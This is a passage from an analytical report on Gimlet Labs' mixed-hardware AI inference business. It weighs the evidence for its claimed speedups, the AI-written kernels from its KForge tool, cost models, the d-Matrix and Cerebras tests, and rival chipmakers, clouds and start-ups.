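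The KForge team's own results differ greatly between two chips. On Nvidia's B200, the team replaced three kernels in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's highly tuned software for running language models. The new kernels ran at 0.99 to 1.43 times the speed of the originals, and the whole model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, produced 2.12% more tokens per second. The overall gain was small because the three kernels account for only part of the running time. KForge could not replace many of the most important kernels because it needed source code to start from, and Nvidia does not publish the code for those. The team turned off TensorRT-LLM's automatic tuning because it made the results vary from run to run, so a customer who leaves it on may see a different gain.

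On Intel's Arc B580, a consumer graphics card with much less hand-tuned software, KForge's kernels averaged 5.13 times the speed of PyTorch on 37 tasks. Some of that speedup came from using 16-bit numbers for matrix multiplication, while KernelBench's standard tasks use 32-bit ones. An engineer could make the same change in PyTorch, and the paper does not separate its effect from that of better code. Still, AI-written kernels plausibly help most on chips that human engineers have given little attention, which would suit Gimlet's aim of making unfamiliar chips usable.

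Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, using 30 operations from the company's AI services, which run on Nvidia H20 GPUs and an unnamed accelerator from another maker. They weighted each operation by how much chip time it used. The best of six general coding agents reached only 10.7% of the hardware's theoretical top speed, and many kernels that passed the tests simply called PyTorch. But when the team gave an agent a library of optimization advice and a way to restart when it got stuck, its kernels beat hand-tuned production kernels on both attention operations they tried.

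By October, the best general model could beat experts without such help, at least on Nvidia chips. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models up to 350 rounds of writing, testing and measuring code on each of 26 tasks for Nvidia's B200. Scores are the code's average speed relative to the first correct version that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote.

| Kernel writer | Without expert advice | With expert advice |
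|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | |

GPT-6 Astra's kernels were on average 15% faster than the experts' without advice and 43% faster with it. The comparison slightly favors the models, because they could tune their code for the exact test cases, while the experts' kernels come from libraries that serve many users. But Gimlet's 2025 results came from much weaker models with at most five tries, so they are weak evidence of what its agents can do now.

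KForge can use any language model, so each time the models improve, Gimlet can support a new chip sooner and with fewer engineers. Its competitors can buy the same models, though, which makes kernel writing alone a weaker advantage. Xing, Zhai and colleagues write in *FlashInfer-Bench* that getting the kernels to work in a live service is still difficult. A kernel that is faster by itself can slow down other kernels by taking up memory they need, or by changing which kernels the automatic tuner selects.

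It is also unclear how far these results apply to the SRAM-based chips central to Gimlet's plans. Sereda and colleagues say KForge supports chips from four makers, but Cerebras and d-Matrix are not among them. Those two companies' chips have their own programming tools and far fewer public examples for a model to learn from, and Gimlet has not published kernel benchmarks for either.

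## How good is the evidence for the claimed speedups?

Kernel benchmarks measure single operations, but Gimlet's investors are funding a complete system whose speed matters as a whole. The company's largest speed claims are for models with more than a trillion parameters. Its best-known hardware test, with the chipmaker d-Matrix, used a model less than an eighth of that size. Its earlier cost figures came from a mathematical model.

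### What the headline claims leave open

Gimlet has described its speedup in several ways since March 2026.

| Statement | Claimed gain | What stays equal | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gimlet Labs, March blog post | 3 to 10 times faster | Power | Frontier models above a trillion parameters, with long contexts |
| Asgar and colleagues, September, chart caption | 3 to 10 times faster | Not stated | "Frontier workloads" |
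| Asgar and colleagues, September, main text | 5 to 10 times faster, or a similar gain in throughput | Power for the first, delay for the second | Not stated |
| Gimlet Labs, September press release | Up to 10 times in throughput and interactivity | Not stated | Not stated |

All of these figures come from Gimlet. It compares its system with "homogeneous" infrastructure, meaning one kind of chip throughout, but doesn't specify in any of the four statements which GPUs it used, what software they ran or how many users they served. In the September blog post, Gimlet gives both 3 and 5 as the lower end of the range without explaining the difference, though the two ranges may cover different workloads.

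The press release is also ambiguous about whether an operator gets 10 times the throughput and 10 times the interactivity at once, or has to choose between them. Getting both would be a far larger gain. The blog post says "or," which is more plausible. Raghuram and colleagues say "and" when explaining a16z's investment, and add that the gains come within the same power limit.

CRN reported in March that the system was 3 to 10 times faster for the same cost as well as the same power. That is a stronger claim, because chips that save power may be expensive. Suppose a mixed system produces five times as many tokens per kilowatt, but its hardware costs twice as much per kilowatt. If hardware accounts for 70% of annual costs, as Gimlet's staff estimate for neoclouds, and other costs stay the same, the total cost per kilowatt rises by 70%. The gain in tokens per dollar is then

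5 ÷ 1.7 = about 2.9 times.

### Why one system can have many speedups

The size of the gain depends on where an operator compares the two systems on the curve of throughput against interactivity, the speed each user gets. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) gives an example of this tradeoff from SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX. Raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the throughput of each GPU by about 97%, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

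The next table compares those two points with a hypothetical mixed system that draws the same power. The last row is for the case where the GPUs cannot reach 1,000 tokens per second for one user.

| Tokens per second for each user | GPU throughput | Mixed system's throughput (invented) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5,900 | 5,900 | None |
| 260 | 200 | 2,000 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 | No meaningful ratio |

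A company could truthfully advertise this system as "up to 10 times" better, even though a customer processing documents overnight would gain nothing from it. A customer who needs 1,000 tokens per second would get a speed that GPUs could not provide at any price.

The size of the claimed speedup also depends on which measure is held constant. If the mixed system produced 5,900 tokens per second at a speed of 260, its maker could claim either 10 times the speed at the same throughput or 30 times the throughput at the same speed.

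Newer GPUs have the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With five requests at once, each user received 160.9 tokens per second, and the total was 804. With 1,536 requests, the total was 61 times higher, at 48,929, but each user's speed was four-fifths lower, at 31.9. With five requests, 90% of users saw their first token within 0.2 seconds, compared with 9.2 seconds with 1,536. Someone comparing a mixed system with a GPU system could therefore get almost any speedup by running one under a light load and the other under a heavy load.

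### The 2025 cost estimates

Gimlet's first system-level figures were about cost. In *Splitting LLM inference across different hardware platforms*, Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues modeled running prefill on Nvidia's B200 and decode on Intel's Gaudi 3. They estimated that this would produce 1.7 times as many tokens per dollar as using one maker's chips. If they are right, each token would cost about 41% less.

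They benchmarked the H100, B200 and Gaudi 3, then fitted a performance model to the results and used it to predict how pairs of chips would perform. They also measured the conversion of the KV cache from Nvidia's format to Intel's, which took only 20 to 50 microseconds. According to the post, running one workload across different makers' chips was still challenging with the software then available.

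The assumptions in the July 2025 paper by Asgar and colleagues cover two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each in 8-bit and 16-bit form. One workload has a 512-token prompt and a 4,096-token answer, as in a reasoning task, and the other reverses those lengths, as in summarizing a document. For interactive use, the first token had to arrive within 250 milliseconds and each later one within 20. For offline use, the planner only had to maximize tokens per dollar.

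| Chips for prefill and decode | Advantage with long prompts | Advantage with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H100 (baseline) | 1 | 1 |
| B200 and B200 | Below 3 times | About 2.5 times |
| B200 and Gaudi 3 | 3 times | Up to 4 times |

The 1.7-fold figure probably comes from comparing the last two rows, since 4 ÷ 2.5 is 1.6 and the chart values are rounded. Much of the fourfold gain over the H100 therefore comes from using a newer Nvidia chip, which does not require combining chips from different makers.

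The other main finding was that pairing older H100s with Intel's Gaudi 3s often cost about the same per token as using only B200s, or slightly less. A company that already owned H100s might therefore keep them for prefill and buy the cheaper Gaudi 3s for decode. Asgar and colleagues expected larger savings if the owner had already paid off part of the GPUs' price, but they left that out of the calculation.

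These results depend heavily on the prices. The paper uses June 2025 reseller prices of $40,000 for a B200 and $12,500 for a Gaudi 3. Dividing price by memory speed, which largely determines decode performance, gives

- B200: $40,000 ÷ 8,000 GB per second = $5.00 for each gigabyte per second
- Gaudi 3: $12,500 ÷ 3,700 GB per second = $3.38 for each gigabyte per second.

At about $27,000 each, a third below the listed price, B200s would cost the same as Gaudi 3 on this measure. Large customers often negotiate discounts, and the prices used here for both chips are more than a year old and may have changed.

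The paper's hourly costs are also hard to reconcile with its financing assumptions. The paper assumes that the owner finances the hardware over four years at 8% interest and pays $0.40 per kilowatt-hour for electricity, but its table lists an operating cost of $0.60 an hour for the H100. Repaying the chip's $25,000 price over four years would take $0.71 an hour even without interest or electricity. The planner may add repayment separately, but the paper does not explain how. If the planner leaves repayment out, it understates the cost of expensive chips, and the case for Gaudi 3 would be stronger than the paper suggests.

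Other assumptions favor mixing. The simulation assumes unlimited hardware and a continuous workload, so it avoids the idle chips that uneven demand can cause. The cost model also excludes one-time engineering, which is likely to be much higher when an operator has to make two companies' chips work together. Both versions of Llama 3 use all their weights for every token, while many of today's large models are divided into experts and use only a few for each token. Gimlet promised benchmarks on such models, but the published estimates do not cover them.

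### The d-Matrix test

The March 2026 test is closer to the system Gimlet sells. It ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on Nvidia B200 GPUs, while a smaller model, with 1.6 billion parameters, predicted tokens on d-Matrix Corsair cards. Prompts were 8,000 tokens long and answers were 1,000. The baseline ran the same smaller model on GPUs and used an equivalent amount of energy.

Gimlet Labs summarized the result as a speedup of 2 to 5 times for complete requests in configurations designed for interactivity, and up to 10 times in those designed to save energy. This comparison is better than the ones behind the headline claims because both sides used speculative decoding. The larger gain probably comes from settings where GPU-only systems save energy by serving big batches, which makes each user wait longer. A customer who wants the fastest possible answers should expect a speedup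 closer to 2 to 5 times.

The companies were less careful in their publicity. In a joint press release with Gimlet, d-Matrix (2026) advertised "10x performance benefits in latency and throughput per Watt" over GPUs alone and left out the lower range. In June, d-Matrix (2026) said that in the test a 24-second response had fallen to less than two seconds, a speedup of more than 12 times, which is above the top of Gimlet's own range.

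The most likely explanation is a different baseline, in which the GPUs did not use speculative decoding. Operators can turn that on without buying new chips. If Corsair made the system 2 to 5 times faster and the final response took two seconds, the GPUs with speculative decoding would have needed 4 to 10 seconds. Most of the 22-second saving would then have come from speculative decoding.

The June press release describes GPUs handling prefill and Corsair handling decode, but in the test it cites, the large model ran on the GPUs for both phases.

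#### Was the test independent?

The test was a joint project by two companies with a product to sell, although d-Matrix called it "independent testing by Gimlet Labs." The post's seven authors include three of Gimlet's founders and Sudeep Bhoja, who is d-Matrix's co-founder and chief technical officer, according to Purdue University's *Sudeep Bhoja*, a short biography. The day after the post appeared, the two companies announced that they would sell the combined system. They also share two investors, M12 and Triatomic, which back Gimlet and are listed among d-Matrix's backers in Purdue University's *Sid Sheth*, a biography of d-Matrix's chief executive. These ties don't make the numbers wrong.

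#### What was measured?

The companies had a working installation to measure, but the summary says only that they "evaluated" the combination. Gimlet used the same word for its 2025 work on Gaudi 3, where it modeled the results for the combined system. Neither the summary nor the two press releases separate measured data points from projected ones or give the share of guesses that the large model accepted.

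That share can change the result a great deal. Suppose a guess takes 30% as long as a check when the small model runs on a GPU and 3% as long on Corsair. These times are invented, but the first is reasonable for a single user, because gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token and the small model has 1.6 billion. With the standard formula for speculative decoding and the best number of guesses in each case, moving the small model to Corsair gives these gains:

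| Chance that each guess is accepted | Gain from moving the small model |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 3.0 times |

Text that is easy to predict, such as routine code, would therefore make the system look better than unusual prose would.

The formula also suggests that the gain might be smaller on the much larger models in Gimlet's headline claims. If a trillion-parameter model used 32 billion parameters for each token, a guess by the 1.6-billion-parameter model would take only about 5% as long as a check, even on a GPU, so a faster guessing chip would save less time. With 80% of guesses accepted and a guessing chip again 10 times as fast, the gain would be about 1.5 times instead of 2.3. Engineers could use the faster chip to run a larger and more accurate guesser, which would recover some of the difference. Gimlet may also divide its largest models in other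 ways. The d-Matrix result therefore doesn't establish the speedup on a trillion-parameter model, which would need its own test.

### Cerebras's production figures

The strongest production result for mixed hardware comes from Cerebras. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that adding AMD GPUs for prefill gave the company's service five times as much throughput per megawatt without slowing it for users. Cerebras measured this on November 14 on a public service running gpt-oss-120b, the model also used in the d-Matrix test. A chart shows about four hours of that afternoon, before and after engineers turned on the new arrangement.

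This is good evidence that two very different chips can share a model in a live service. But the baseline here is a system of only Cerebras machines, while Gimlet's is GPUs. The result shows that a company with Cerebras's wafer-sized processors should add GPUs, but it doesn't measure how much a GPU owner would gain by adding Cerebras machines.

A simple calculation shows how such a large gain could arise. Suppose that reading prompts had taken up 85% of the Cerebras systems' capacity. Moving that work elsewhere would let them write

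1 ÷ 0.15 = about 6.7 times as many answers.

If the GPUs increased power use by a third, throughput per megawatt would rise fivefold. Both percentages are hypothetical. If prompts had taken up only half the capacity, the gain would be less than double. The fivefold gain therefore depends on that service's traffic, and an operator whose users write short prompts and want long answers would gain less.

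A rise in demand during the afternoon could also have added to the apparent gain, because throughput on a shared service depends on how many requests arrive. Talpade gives neither the number of requests nor the absolute speeds. A sustained fivefold jump immediately after the change would be hard to explain by demand alone, but running the same requests on both systems would show how much of the gain came from the change itself.

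Gimlet is one of Cerebras's early-access partners for this technology. Cerebras offers partners software for both phases and for moving the KV cache between them, so if Gimlet reaches its target of 3,000 tokens per second, outsiders will still need to know which company's software produced that speed.

### Results from outside researchers

Academic results support the general idea but show smaller gains. According to Asgar and colleagues, Splitwise achieved 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost by separating prefill from decode. But its best setup used H100s for both phases when power was fixed and A100s for both when cost was fixed. Using H100s for prefill and A100s for decode did well on both measures but was not the best on either. Most of the benefit therefore came from separating the phases, which does not require different kinds of chip.

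Wei and colleagues' system provides better evidence for mixing chips from different makers. It showed gains of up to 3.2 times, but a loss with a small model and short prompts. Gimlet's technique is probably similarly sensitive to the workload.

For SRAM-based chips, Usami and colleagues' comparison of a 72-card GroqRack with a single A100 says little about performance for the same power.

ByteDance's large deployment of MegaScale-Infer, which splits attention from feed-forward layers, shows that finer splits can work at scale. But FastAFD, which uses the same split, gained at most 45%, far below Gimlet's claims. Neither was tested on a combination of GPUs and SRAM-based chips, where the difference in memory speed is much greater. The outside research therefore does not rule out larger gains at very high speeds, but it does not confirm a tenfold one.

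### How much could better GPU software achieve?

A speedup is a ratio, so a slow baseline raises it just as a fast new system does. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X ran the open model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per GPU in February 2026. By May, after three changes to an open-source inference program, the same chip ran the same model at 3,660, a 19-fold gain from software alone. Wing is a venture firm and appears to be one of Gimlet's investors.

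GPU performance also depends on how the GPUs are connected. Wing cites SemiAnalysis measurements of the B200 running DeepSeek R1: each GPU produced 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. An operator who used the server as the baseline could report a fourfold gain over "GPUs" even if its system was slower than Nvidia's rack.

Those examples concern throughput, but Gimlet's main selling point is speed for individual users, and software can make GPUs much faster in that respect too. A program called TileRT combines thousands of separate kernels into one that keeps running throughout decode, which avoids the delay of launching each one. Shan and colleagues tested it on eight B200s with GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter open model, using the same prompt and answer lengths as in the d-Matrix test.

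| System | Number format | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional system | 8-bit | 113.6 |
| Best conventional system | 4-bit | 181.4 |
| TileRT on eight B200s | 8-bit | 340 |

TileRT was three times as fast as the best conventional system using 8-bit numbers, without new hardware. If Gimlet had measured a threefold speedup over that system, it would be as fast as TileRT.

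But TileRT serves only one request at a time on each group of GPUs, and supports few models. In the same benchmark, a conventional system using Nvidia's GB300 served 12 users at 154 tokens per second each, and each GPU processed 50% more tokens in total than with TileRT. Mixed hardware could still have an advantage if it served many more users at speeds similar to TileRT's. Shan and colleagues also accept that SRAM-based chips can reach speeds that GPUs cannot, because software cannot make the GPU's memory faster.

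Tuning can help at heavier loads too. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's software reached three times vLLM's peak throughput with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s, and doubled each user's speed with more than 100 sessions at once. doubleAI sells this software, so its figures have the same commercial bias as Gimlet's.

New GPUs raise the baseline as well. NVIDIA (2026) published provisional results for its Vera Rubin system and the older GB300 on Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, with each user receiving an average of at least 50 tokens per second:

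- Vera Rubin: 41,414 tokens per second ÷ 100.89 kilowatts = about 410 per kilowatt
- GB300: 2,210 tokens per second ÷ 60 kilowatts = about 37 per kilowatt.

The newer system was 11 times as efficient at that speed, slightly more than the top of Gimlet's claimed range. This does not mean that Vera Rubin cancels out Gimlet's advantage, because the gap would probably be different at another speed and Gimlet can also put newer GPUs in its own mixed systems. But a "10 times" claim made in September could mean very different things depending on whether the baseline was a B200, a GB300 or a Vera Rubin, and Gimlet did not specify which in its announcements.

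### The test that is missing

The evidence lacks a test by an outside organization that runs the same large model, with the same requests, on Gimlet's mixed system and on a well-tuned system of current GPUs. The test would have to cover a range of loads and measure the power drawn by every part of both systems, including the network. The GPU system should use speculative decoding and separate prefill from decode where that helps. Ideally, Nvidia or another company with an interest in making GPUs look good would tune it.

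Suitable benchmarks already exist. MLPerf Endpoints, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, reports speed and throughput at many loads, and its tasks include long coding sessions by AI agents. It also checks answer quality, which matters because an operator can gain speed by storing a model's weights less precisely. InferenceX is adding a test that replays real coding sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. That is much closer to the context lengths in Gimlet's claims than the 8,000-token prompts in the d-Matrix test.

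The analyst firm Intellyx reports that Gimlet has joined MLCommons and contributes to its MLPerf Inference benchmark. Membership would make it easier for Gimlet to submit its system, but the September press release cites no MLPerf result to support its claims.

Even a good benchmark could overstate the speedup from mixed hardware if its workload were fixed. Gimlet could choose the right number of each chip for the prompts and answers in the test, but a customer's traffic changes from hour to hour. A fairer test would change the length of the prompts partway through, keep the same chips, and measure how much of the speedup remained. It would also report the price of both systems, since a customer paying for tokens cares about cost as well as power.

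## What can chipmakers, cloud companies and rival start-ups do instead?

Customers can now buy fast inference on mixed hardware from several companies besides Gimlet. In March Gimlet promoted its product as the world's first and only "multi-silicon inference cloud," according to SiliconANGLE's *Multichip inference cloud startup Gimlet Labs receives $80M* (2026). In September it still called itself "the only AI cloud built with multi-silicon inference software and heterogeneous infrastructure."

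The claim was easier to defend in March. Amazon had announced a service combining its own chips with Cerebras processors ten days before Gimlet's Series A, but had not launched it. By mid-November Cerebras was splitting a model between AMD's GPUs and its own processors on a public service, so Gimlet was no longer the only one in the ordinary sense. Gimlet may still combine chips from more makers, or divide models in more ways, than any other cloud, but no outsider has published a comparison. General Compute, a San Francisco start-up, also calls itself "the world's first heterogeneous inference cloud."

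The main alternatives differ in who chooses the chips and makes them work together.

| Who controls the combination | Chips | How the work is divided | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its own GPUs and Groq 3 chips | Within one model | Nebius is the first AI cloud to deploy it |
| Nvidia and Cerebras | Nvidia GB300 and Cerebras CS-3 | Prefill and decode | First customer deployments have begun |
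| Cerebras | AMD GPUs and CS-3 | Prefill and decode | In production |
| Amazon | Its own Trainium chips and CS-3 | Prefill and decode | Announced in March; Amazon has early access to Cerebras's software |
| Marlowe | Etched chips at one site, AMD at another | Each site suits a type of work | First site due in December |
| General Compute | GPUs, Cerebras, SambaNova and Positron | Sends each call to a suitable chip | First major deployments due in early 2027 |

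### Chipmakers that work together directly

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, which designs SRAM-based chips, in a deal worth about $20 billion, according to ABI Research. Most of Groq's staff moved to Nvidia, but Groq remained an independent company. The deal led to the Groq 3 chip, which Nvidia sells in racks that work alongside its Rubin GPUs. Nvidia named the neocloud Nebius as the first to put the racks into production, and Groq also plans to use them.

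A buyer of this system gets both kinds of chip and the software from one company, which is responsible for making them work together. But the buyer also depends even more on Nvidia. The deal was worth nearly seven times Gimlet's valuation, which suggests that Nvidia considers fast decode very valuable and wanted to control the technology.

Nvidia has also begun working with Cerebras, whose chips compete with the Groq 3. On December 1, 2026, it announced a multiyear collaboration and a joint design in which Nvidia's Dynamo software routes and schedules requests. A rack of GB300 GPUs processes the prompt, and a Cerebras CS-3 generates the answer. A Cerebras program called KVPortal sends the KV cache from the GPUs over Ethernet directly into the CS-3's memory, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026). Operators can switch the GPUs to other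 work when fewer prompts arrive, so fewer chips sit idle.

The companies plan to offer the system through Cerebras's cloud by the end of 2026 and add newer machines from both makers in 2027. They are also considering NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting other companies' chips to its fast internal network. If that works, it could make finer splits more practical.

NVIDIA and Cerebras have not published speed results for the combination. They also did not disclose financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026), so it is unclear how committed they are to the partnership.

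The joint design separates only prefill from decode, while Gimlet also offers finer splits. But Asgar and colleagues themselves say that separating prefill from decode gives the lowest delay of the three methods, so the customers who care most about speed, and would pay most for it, may not need the other two. Finer splits would matter more to a customer whose model is too large for the fast chips, or who wants more throughput from them.

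Cerebras also lets other companies build their own version of its service with AMD GPUs. Talpade describes two options:

- With the complete software package, a partner chooses the prefill chips and Cerebras supplies programs for every stage. Cerebras recommends this to partners that want to launch quickly.
- With the smaller development kit, a partner keeps its own routing and prefill software and connects them to Cerebras's decode program. The kit includes a simulated Cerebras machine, so engineers can test their code without a real one.

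Both options make it easier to combine GPUs with Cerebras processors. This helps Gimlet, which has early access, but Amazon, General Compute and the inference company Fireworks AI also have early access. Cerebras (2026) announced in August that it is also working with Callosum, a London company that makes software for running agents on mixed hardware. Access to Cerebras's technology therefore does little to set Gimlet apart.

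Other chipmakers have similar plans. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD and Cerebras had announced a combination of AMD's Helios racks with Cerebras processors but had not explained how the machines would be connected. In April 2026 Intel and SambaNova announced a system that combines Intel's CPUs with SambaNova's inference chips and works with any maker's GPUs, according to ABI Research. SambaNova's chips can handle all of inference or only decode. The Intel system is the closest of these to Gimlet's approach because the customer can choose the GPU, but the CPUs and inference chips still come from Intel and SambaNova.

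### Cloud companies and laboratories

Amazon's system uses Trainium for prefill and the Cerebras CS-3 for decode. Amazon (2026) said it would offer the system through Bedrock, its service for using AI models over the internet. Bedrock customers can then get tokens faster without signing a contract with another cloud company or managing the chips. Amazon designs Trainium, so it does not pay another chipmaker's profit margin on the prefill half.

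Burke (2026), in *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration*, calls the integration a significant departure from relying on GPUs and says it raises questions about how the largest clouds will compete on speed. Amazon's rivals could build their own systems, which would give Gimlet competitors that already have data centers and millions of customers, or they could buy the technology, possibly from Gimlet.

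Large AI labs can also buy specialized chips directly. OpenAI has agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras through 2028 for more than $10 billion, according to The AI Track's *AWS Expands Cloud Infrastructure With Cerebras AI Inference Systems*. Gimlet's agreement with Cerebras is for about 100 megawatts.

A company with enough engineers can also build difficult parts of the software without Gimlet. ByteDance, for example, has deployed MegaScale-Infer, and Moonshot AI has worked on the Mooncake system.

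For a large buyer, the choice depends on how Gimlet's fee compares with the cost of an in-house team. Suppose Gimlet charged 5% of what a customer spends on computing, and a team able to do the same work cost $50 million a year. Building it in-house would be cheaper once annual spending passed

$50 million ÷ 0.05 = $1 billion.

Both figures are invented, but OpenAI's Cerebras purchase alone would come to more than $3 billion a year if spread over three years, well above that threshold. The calculation also leaves out losses from delay. If an in-house team needed a year to match Gimlet, a laboratory short of capacity could lose far more than $50 million that year.

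The Information reported that OpenAI hired Gimlet to optimize models for Cerebras chips, which suggests that even a very large buyer may want outside help. But OpenAI buys those chips itself, and Gimlet would earn much less from this engineering work than from selling OpenAI computing capacity. OpenAI could also stop paying once its own engineers had learned to do the work.

### Marlowe and other start-ups

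Marlowe is one of the newest and best-funded rivals. Two former Microsoft executives, Dan Lewis and Kutta Srinivasan, founded it in May 2026, and in November it announced a $277 million seed round at a $1.15 billion valuation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Marlowe raises a $277M seed* that Marlowe's first site, built around chips from the start-up Etched, will open in December and mainly serve a large AI coding company. A second site, with AMD's Helios racks, is due in the second quarter of 2027.

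Marlowe calls its data centers "multi-silicon" and plans to design each one for a particular type of work, such as coding agents or voice assistants. It has not said that it will divide one model between Etched and AMD chips. Keeping each model on one type of chip would be simpler than Gimlet's approach, but it would give up the main source of Gimlet's claimed speedup.

Marlowe expects two to three times as much output per watt and per dollar as ordinary GPU clouds. It argues that gains of 10% to 20% in chips, networking, power management and software will multiply together, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Marlowe's $277M and the Multi-Silicon Bet on AI Inference* (2026). Four such gains give

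- 10% each: 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = about 1.5 times
- 20% each: 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = about 2.1 times.

If every gain were 20%, the four areas would just reach the bottom of Marlowe's range, and reaching three times would take six such gains. The range is the company's own estimate, as Globes' *Susan brothers in next generation AI infrastructure venture* (2026) points out, and Marlowe has not yet opened a site where anyone could test it.

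Marlowe has about 30 employees and has signed three customers. Each site will draw tens of megawatts, and the founders plan to prove the approach at this scale before financing more sites one by one. Gimlet is ahead of Marlowe in both running systems and planned capacity. But Marlowe's quick start shows that experienced founders can raise enough money to enter this market within months.

General Compute describes a business closer to Gimlet's. It buys chips from several makers, installs them in rented data center space and sends each step of an agent's work to the type of chip that suits it. It announced a $100 million Series A in October and has more than 50 megawatts of capacity in its pipeline. Its speed claims need the same caution as Gimlet's, since it advertises results "up to 40x faster than GPUs" in the subheading of one press release and "up to 20x faster" in the same release's list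 of features.

Sending a whole call to the best chip is easier than dividing a single model between chips. This simpler approach may capture much of the benefit for an agent that uses a small model to search and a large one to write code. For one large model that has to answer quickly, it helps only if a single kind of chip can run the whole model well.

Several of Gimlet's investors have also backed these rivals. 645 Ventures invested in General Compute, and Eclipse led an early round in Marlowe. HedgeCo Insights' *Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe* (2026) lists Emergence Capital as another Marlowe investor, which appears to be the same firm that invested in Gimlet. These investors may expect the market to support several companies, or they may be unsure which one will succeed. Eclipse's position is the most awkward, because its chief executive, Lior Susan, is also executive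 chairman of Marlowe, which could compete with Gimlet for customers and chips.

Most inference clouds still work mostly within one class of hardware, according to Sacra's *Gimlet Mixed-Silicon Inference Runtime*, but they can compete with Gimlet for customers who care more about price and reliability than extreme speed. Baseten, for example, lets customers choose different hardware for each step of a workflow, and TensorWave runs a cloud entirely on AMD chips. Uniform hardware is easier to run. Fireworks AI's early access to the Cerebras software suggests that established inference companies may add mixed hardware without rebuilding their business around it.

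The start-ups Luminal and Kernelize compete only with Gimlet's software, and could take some of its software customers without building a data center. According to Sacra's profile of Gimlet, its business overlaps heavily with Luminal's, and Kernelize is building tools that would make it easier for other companies to support new chips.

### Software that anyone can use

Nvidia released Dynamo 1.0, an open-source platform, in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces platform for large-scale AI training and inference* (2026). Dynamo separates prefill from decode, assigns work to GPUs and sends requests to suitable machines. The Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle clouds support it, according to Nvidia's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and OCI Boost AI Inference Performance for Cloud Customers*. The popular open-source programs vLLM, SGLang and llm-d can also split the two phases,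 according to Cerebras.

According to Sacra, Nvidia's Dynamo software splits work within groups of GPUs, while Gimlet's splits it across different kinds of chip. Nvidia's agreement with Cerebras weakens this contrast, because Dynamo now coordinates both companies' machines. Sacra calls Nvidia "the main structural risk" to Gimlet. Nvidia can afford to give Dynamo away because it earns its money from chips, while Gimlet has to charge for its software or for the tokens it produces.

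An operator using free software still has to deal with kernels, number formats, the network and failures. Gimlet's software also looks for the best places to divide a model. An operator who wants one of the standard pairings may not need that, because the chipmakers have already chosen where to split the work.

### Can other companies copy Gimlet's work?

Gimlet argues that its advantage comes from supporting many chips. Getting a model to run well on one chip requires close cooperation with the chip's maker, Serrino told Sekar and Lyons. Moving the model to another chip takes more work, and splitting it between chips takes even more.

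The argument is strongest when many customers want many chips. Suppose 10 cloud companies each want to support 6 kinds of chip. If they work separately, they need

10 × 6 = 60 projects.

Gimlet could do the basic work for each chip once, in 6 projects, and then install the result for all 10 customers. The installations would still need some engineering, but probably much less than the 54 projects they replace.

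A lab that wants only Nvidia GPUs and Cerebras processors has two chips to support, and the chipmakers now provide much of the software for combining them. Gimlet therefore offers less to a large lab with one preferred combination than to a sovereign cloud. This is a problem for Gimlet if it expects most of its revenue to come from frontier labs.

Marlowe's chief executive, Lewis, agrees that the work is hard, saying that a new chip will not produce tokens just because someone plugs it in. This supports Gimlet's view that integration is valuable, but it also means at least one rival intends to sell the same skill.

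Gimlet's staff also argue that chipmakers need an outside partner. They told Sekar and Lyons that chip companies had tried to run their own clouds, but that large customers did not want to rewrite their models for a service tied to one chip. Sacra's *Gimlet as chip vendor enabler* treats chipmakers as a second group of customers for Gimlet, because businesses won't buy their chips until real models run reliably on them.

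This seems plausible for a small chipmaker such as d-Matrix, but it doesn't describe Cerebras well. Cerebras plans 700 megawatts of data center capacity. By the end of 2027, it expects to use mixed hardware across hundreds of megawatts in its own cloud and its partners' data centers. Cerebras still benefits from selling through Gimlet, but it has other ways to reach customers.

### Are neoclouds tied to one chipmaker?

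Gimlet's staff gave Sekar and Lyons no figures to support their claim that chipmakers' stakes keep most neoclouds from buying elsewhere.

Chipmakers have invested in at least two cloud companies that use their chips. AMD has invested in TensorWave, which uses only AMD chips. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Nebius in 2026, and Nebius then became the first AI cloud to deploy the Groq 3, so even its new system, which combines two kinds of chip, uses Nvidia's technology for both.

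But the investments may not have caused those choices. A chipmaker has an obvious reason to invest in a company that has already decided to use its chips. To show that the investments prevent neoclouds from diversifying, Gimlet would need to point to contracts that restrict purchases, or to companies that wanted other chips and could not buy them.

Gimlet's newest and most similar rivals appear to have avoided the problem, although its claim may well be true of many older neoclouds. Neither Marlowe nor General Compute named a chipmaker among its investors when it announced its latest round, but both lists were incomplete. General Compute is borrowing up to $400 million from the lender Upper90 to help pay for its hardware, an arrangement that gives no chipmaker a stake.

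### Is Gimlet itself neutral?

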